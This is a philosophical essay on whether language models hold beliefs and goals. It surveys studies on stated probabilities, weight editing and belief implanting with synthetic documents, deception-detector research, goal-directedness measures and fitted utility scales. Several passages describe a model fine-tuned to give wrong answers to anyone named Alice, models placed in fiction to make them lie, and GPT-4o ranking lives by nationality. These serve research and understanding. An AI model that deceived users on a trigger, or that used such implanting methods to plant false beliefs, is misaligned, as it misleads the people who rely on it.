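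Suppose a patient may have an infection. We ask a model for the probability, then whether to give a drug that is worth giving if the probability is above 30%, and then whether to accept an even-odds bet that the patient is infected. If the model's degree of belief is 0.4, it should answer "40%", recommend the drug and refuse the bet. A model that answers "40%" but withholds the drug and accepts the bet is not acting on any single degree of belief.

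Earlier studies had reported that models' stated beliefs don't match their actions, and that their stated probabilities break the rules of probability. The 2026 study, by contrast, finds that the probabilities a model states in words are fairly good measures of the hidden number, especially in highly capable models. So for these models, a stated probability helps predict how they will answer other questions about the same case. The study notes that decision problems of this kind are a very limited part of what people use language models for.

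This is good evidence for the prediction claim, and better evidence than a run of correct answers, since a reference book contains correct answers too. It is weaker evidence for the inner-role claim, because many unconnected mechanisms could produce answers that happen to fit one number, although this is less likely when the questions are more varied.

### Implanting a belief

If people came to believe that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome, they would change their travel plans and name the tower if asked what there was to see in Rome. Kevin Meng and colleagues tried to give a language model, GPT-J, this false belief. They first located the activations that mattered most when the model completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Then they changed the weights in that part of the model so that it would produce "Rome".

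As Chalmers describes the results, the change spread to some related outputs. The edited model advised people to fly to Rome if they wanted to see the tower. But it did not produce "the Eiffel Tower" when the text began with "Rome has a tower called". The method also seemed to act on words rather than concepts, since the model handled "cheese" and "fromage" separately. By the standard of projection, the researchers had implanted something much narrower than a belief, because it let us predict what the model would write after "Eiffel Tower" but not after "Rome".

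In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Stewart Slocum and colleagues tested how deeply a fact can be implanted in a language model. They checked whether the fact affected answers to questions several logical steps away, whether it survived when they challenged the model or told it to examine its own answers, and whether probes could distinguish it from facts the model had learned normally. Neither stating the fact in a prompt nor editing the model's weights directly implanted it deeply. Further training on many artificial documents that took the fact for granted worked much better. Facts implanted this way often behaved like ordinary knowledge, but those that contradicted basic facts about the world remained brittle.

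The last result fits the inner-role claim better than a clean success would have. If each fact were an isolated habit of producing certain words, it shouldn't matter much whether a new one contradicted the others, but it should matter if the model uses the facts together. The study also shows that it is unsafe to infer a belief from a direct answer, because a shallow edit and a deep one can both make a model answer "Rome".

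### Role-play and changes of context

When an actor playing a murderer says he has killed a man, nobody thinks he believes it. Language models also play roles, often readily, but it is harder to say what they believe while doing so. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses this problem in research that needs examples of models lying. Because chatbots normally behave as honest assistants, researchers often place them in a fictional situation that encourages deception. This makes it unclear whether a false statement contradicts what the model believes or is just part of the story.

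We could try to find out by looking for beliefs that carry over into the role. Suppose a model is playing a man who thinks the Earth is flat, and the story requires him to call a friend in Tokyo at breakfast. If the model works out the time difference correctly, information about the round Earth is still guiding its output while it plays the role. If the whole story becomes consistent with a flat Earth, we have less reason to say that the model "really" believes the Earth is round.

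Smith and colleagues also argue that a prompt can sometimes seem to change a model's belief instead of making it lie, so a model that contradicts itself across two conversations may be honest in both. A model may also say something false without having any view about the listener. Their example is a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice. It might be trying to mislead Alice, but more probably it has learned a response to her name. They compare it to a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden. The dog may have a theory about what its owner will think, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. One way to tell is to see whether it stops whining once the owner is clearly sceptical.

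Goldstein and Levinstein think this sensitivity to prompts may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. They sketch two replies. The first is that each conversation involves a new agent with its own beliefs and goals. Chalmers similarly thinks that we talk to a virtual entity that lasts as long as the memory of a conversation, rather than to the model or the hardware. The second reply is that a model has stable beliefs and a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says what it doesn't believe.

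The first reply preserves belief but faces a problem that Kim's critics would recognise. Block joked that if human brains vary too much, Kim will end up with "Ned-pain-now". Similarly, if every conversation has its own believer, nothing guarantees that what we learn about one will apply to the next. In practice much carries over, because all the conversations use the same weights. A model that correctly places Paris in France today will almost certainly do so tomorrow, whereas its enthusiasm for a user's poem may not last beyond the conversation. So it seems better to ask how far each attitude extends across conversations than to decide once and for all how many believers there are.

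The second reply is harder to test. If we can explain every inconsistency as a lie, no answer can count against the beliefs we attribute to the system. The reply becomes a serious hypothesis only when it predicts which users will get which answer.

### Goals that someone wrote down

One AI agent in Smallville had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, which the programmers had written into her initial description. She met every other resident, invited them, asked what activities they would like and used their answers to plan the party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that little besides this goal connects her many conversations that day. Someone who knew about the party could have predicted much of what she did, while a list of her words alone would not have shown what they had in common.

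In this case we know the goal is there, since it is a sentence in a file and the program is built to act on it. Like a pen, the agent is predictable because a designer brought the relevant features together. We can expect the same of another agent with the same design, but not of a language model without such a file. We have to infer that model's goals, if it has any, from its behaviour.

Goldstein and Levinstein look for such evidence in games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Mei and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT running GPT-3.5 made higher offers if it had previously played the responder. With GPT-4, its offers didn't change, but it asked for less as the responder if it had previously made the offers. Goldstein and Levinstein think this suggests planning but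 doesn't establish it. The results are also a reason to be cautious about projecting goals onto models, because the goals each model seemed to have depended on the role it had just played, and the two models changed in different ways.

Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a general measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. The measure is, roughly, how much better than chance we can predict a system's choices by supposing that it is trying to get outcomes with high utility, while allowing for some randomness. In the simplest case the system repeatedly chooses between two options, and picks the one with higher utility a fraction *q* of the time. Measured in bits, its score for each choice is:

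> 1 − H(q)

Here H is the same function as for Dennett's frames of dots, so the score equals what his black bars saved per dot when a fraction *q* of the dots had the right colour. A system that picks the better option 90% of the time scores about 0.53, and one that picks at random scores 0. The measure has the same problem of too many patterns, since we can always invent a utility function that assigns high utility to whatever the system did. It is therefore informative only if we limit the utility functions we consider, or choose one beforehand and test it on new choices.

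### Fitting utilities to choices

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues applied a similar idea to language models in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes and repeatedly asked models which of two they would prefer. They then fitted a scale on which each outcome *x* has an average utility μₓ and a spread σₓ, which allows for inconsistent answers. With Φ standing for the cumulative normal distribution, the chance of choosing *x* over *y* is:

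> P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

If three outcomes have average utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and spreads that make the denominator equal to 1, the model should choose the first over the second 69% of the time, and the second over the third equally often. We can then predict, without testing that pair, that it should choose the first over the third 84% of the time. If it instead chose the third more often than the first, no scale of this kind would fit its choices.

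The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, but the scale has only 1,000 numbers, so it could easily have fit the preferences poorly. Mazeika and colleagues found that the fit improved as models became more capable. The largest models also rarely had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Some of the preferences were disturbing. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o ranked lives in the United States below lives in China, and those below lives in Pakistan.

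This is evidence of order in the models' choices, since some of them predict others. But the choices are all answers to one type of question, which is far from enough to show that the models have goals. People who value one life above another would probably show it when deciding whom to help, as well as in questionnaires. The researchers also found that more capable models tended to favour outcomes with high utility when they could answer more freely, which is some evidence of a wider pattern. A stronger test would be to fit the scale to a model's questionnaire answers and then use it to predict how the model distributes money as an agent.

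There is also evidence that the answers depend on how the questions are asked. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, studied surveys of models' cultural values. They found that the values a model expressed varied greatly with the format of the questions, and that its values on some topics poorly predicted its values on others. When a question forces a choice between two outcomes, a model that would treat two lives as equal if it could say so has to pick one, and a slight tilt in its answers then looks like a preference.

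The two studies are compatible, because a model's choices can be orderly within one format and different in another. Similarly, the brain patterns that predicted fear of spiders in Wang's scans did not predict fear of heights. For now, "goal" works well for predicting new cases with agents like those in Smallville, whose designer wrote the goal down, and much less well with preferences that researchers infer from a model's answers.

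### From people to machines

Chalmers warns that principles of human psychology may not hold for AI systems, even if humans and AI systems both have beliefs and desires. He makes an exception for the principle that a system which wants something will do what it believes will bring that thing about, because he thinks this is part of what "believe" and "want" mean. But if the principle is true by definition, it can't support the same-kind claim, just as we learn nothing about octopuses from "pain causes wincing" if wincing is part of the definition of pain. Support would have to come from findings about human belief that could have turned out not to hold for a machine.

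Some do seem to carry over. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a study in which Sang Michael Xie and colleagues gave GPT-2 a few examples of a task and compared its next answers with those of an ideal reasoner who follows the rules of probability. GPT-2 improved with more examples much as the ideal reasoner did. People often learn well from a few examples too. This resembles Shepard's law about unfamiliar fruit, which Block expected to find in any well-designed creature. Where there is one best way to learn from evidence, we can expect people and machines to come close to it even if their internal workings differ.

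The findings that don't carry over tend to depend on how a system stores what it has learned. People who learn that a tower is in Rome can usually use the fact in both directions, but the edited GPT-J could not. People also keep many of the beliefs they form in conversation. A standard language model can use what a user tells it, but it doesn't retain that information for the next conversation unless engineers add a separate memory. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that we expect a person's beliefs to be largely stable from day to day, but they hesitate to require this of machines.

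A psychologist might see this as a reason to divide the category, as researchers divided memory after H.M.'s operation. A model stores what it learned in training in its weights, and what it has picked up from the current conversation in its activations. Philosophers already distinguish *dispositional* beliefs, which we have even when asleep, from *occurrent* ones, which are active at the moment. Chalmers applies this distinction to weights and activations, as do Goldstein and Levinstein. An occurrent belief often becomes a dispositional one in people, but never in a standard model with fixed weights, so studying how well a model takes in new facts during a conversation is little help in correcting a false belief it learned in training. Chalmers thinks it entirely possible that researchers will need to refine "belief" and "desire" to explain AI systems well, and this distinction would be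 a natural place to start.
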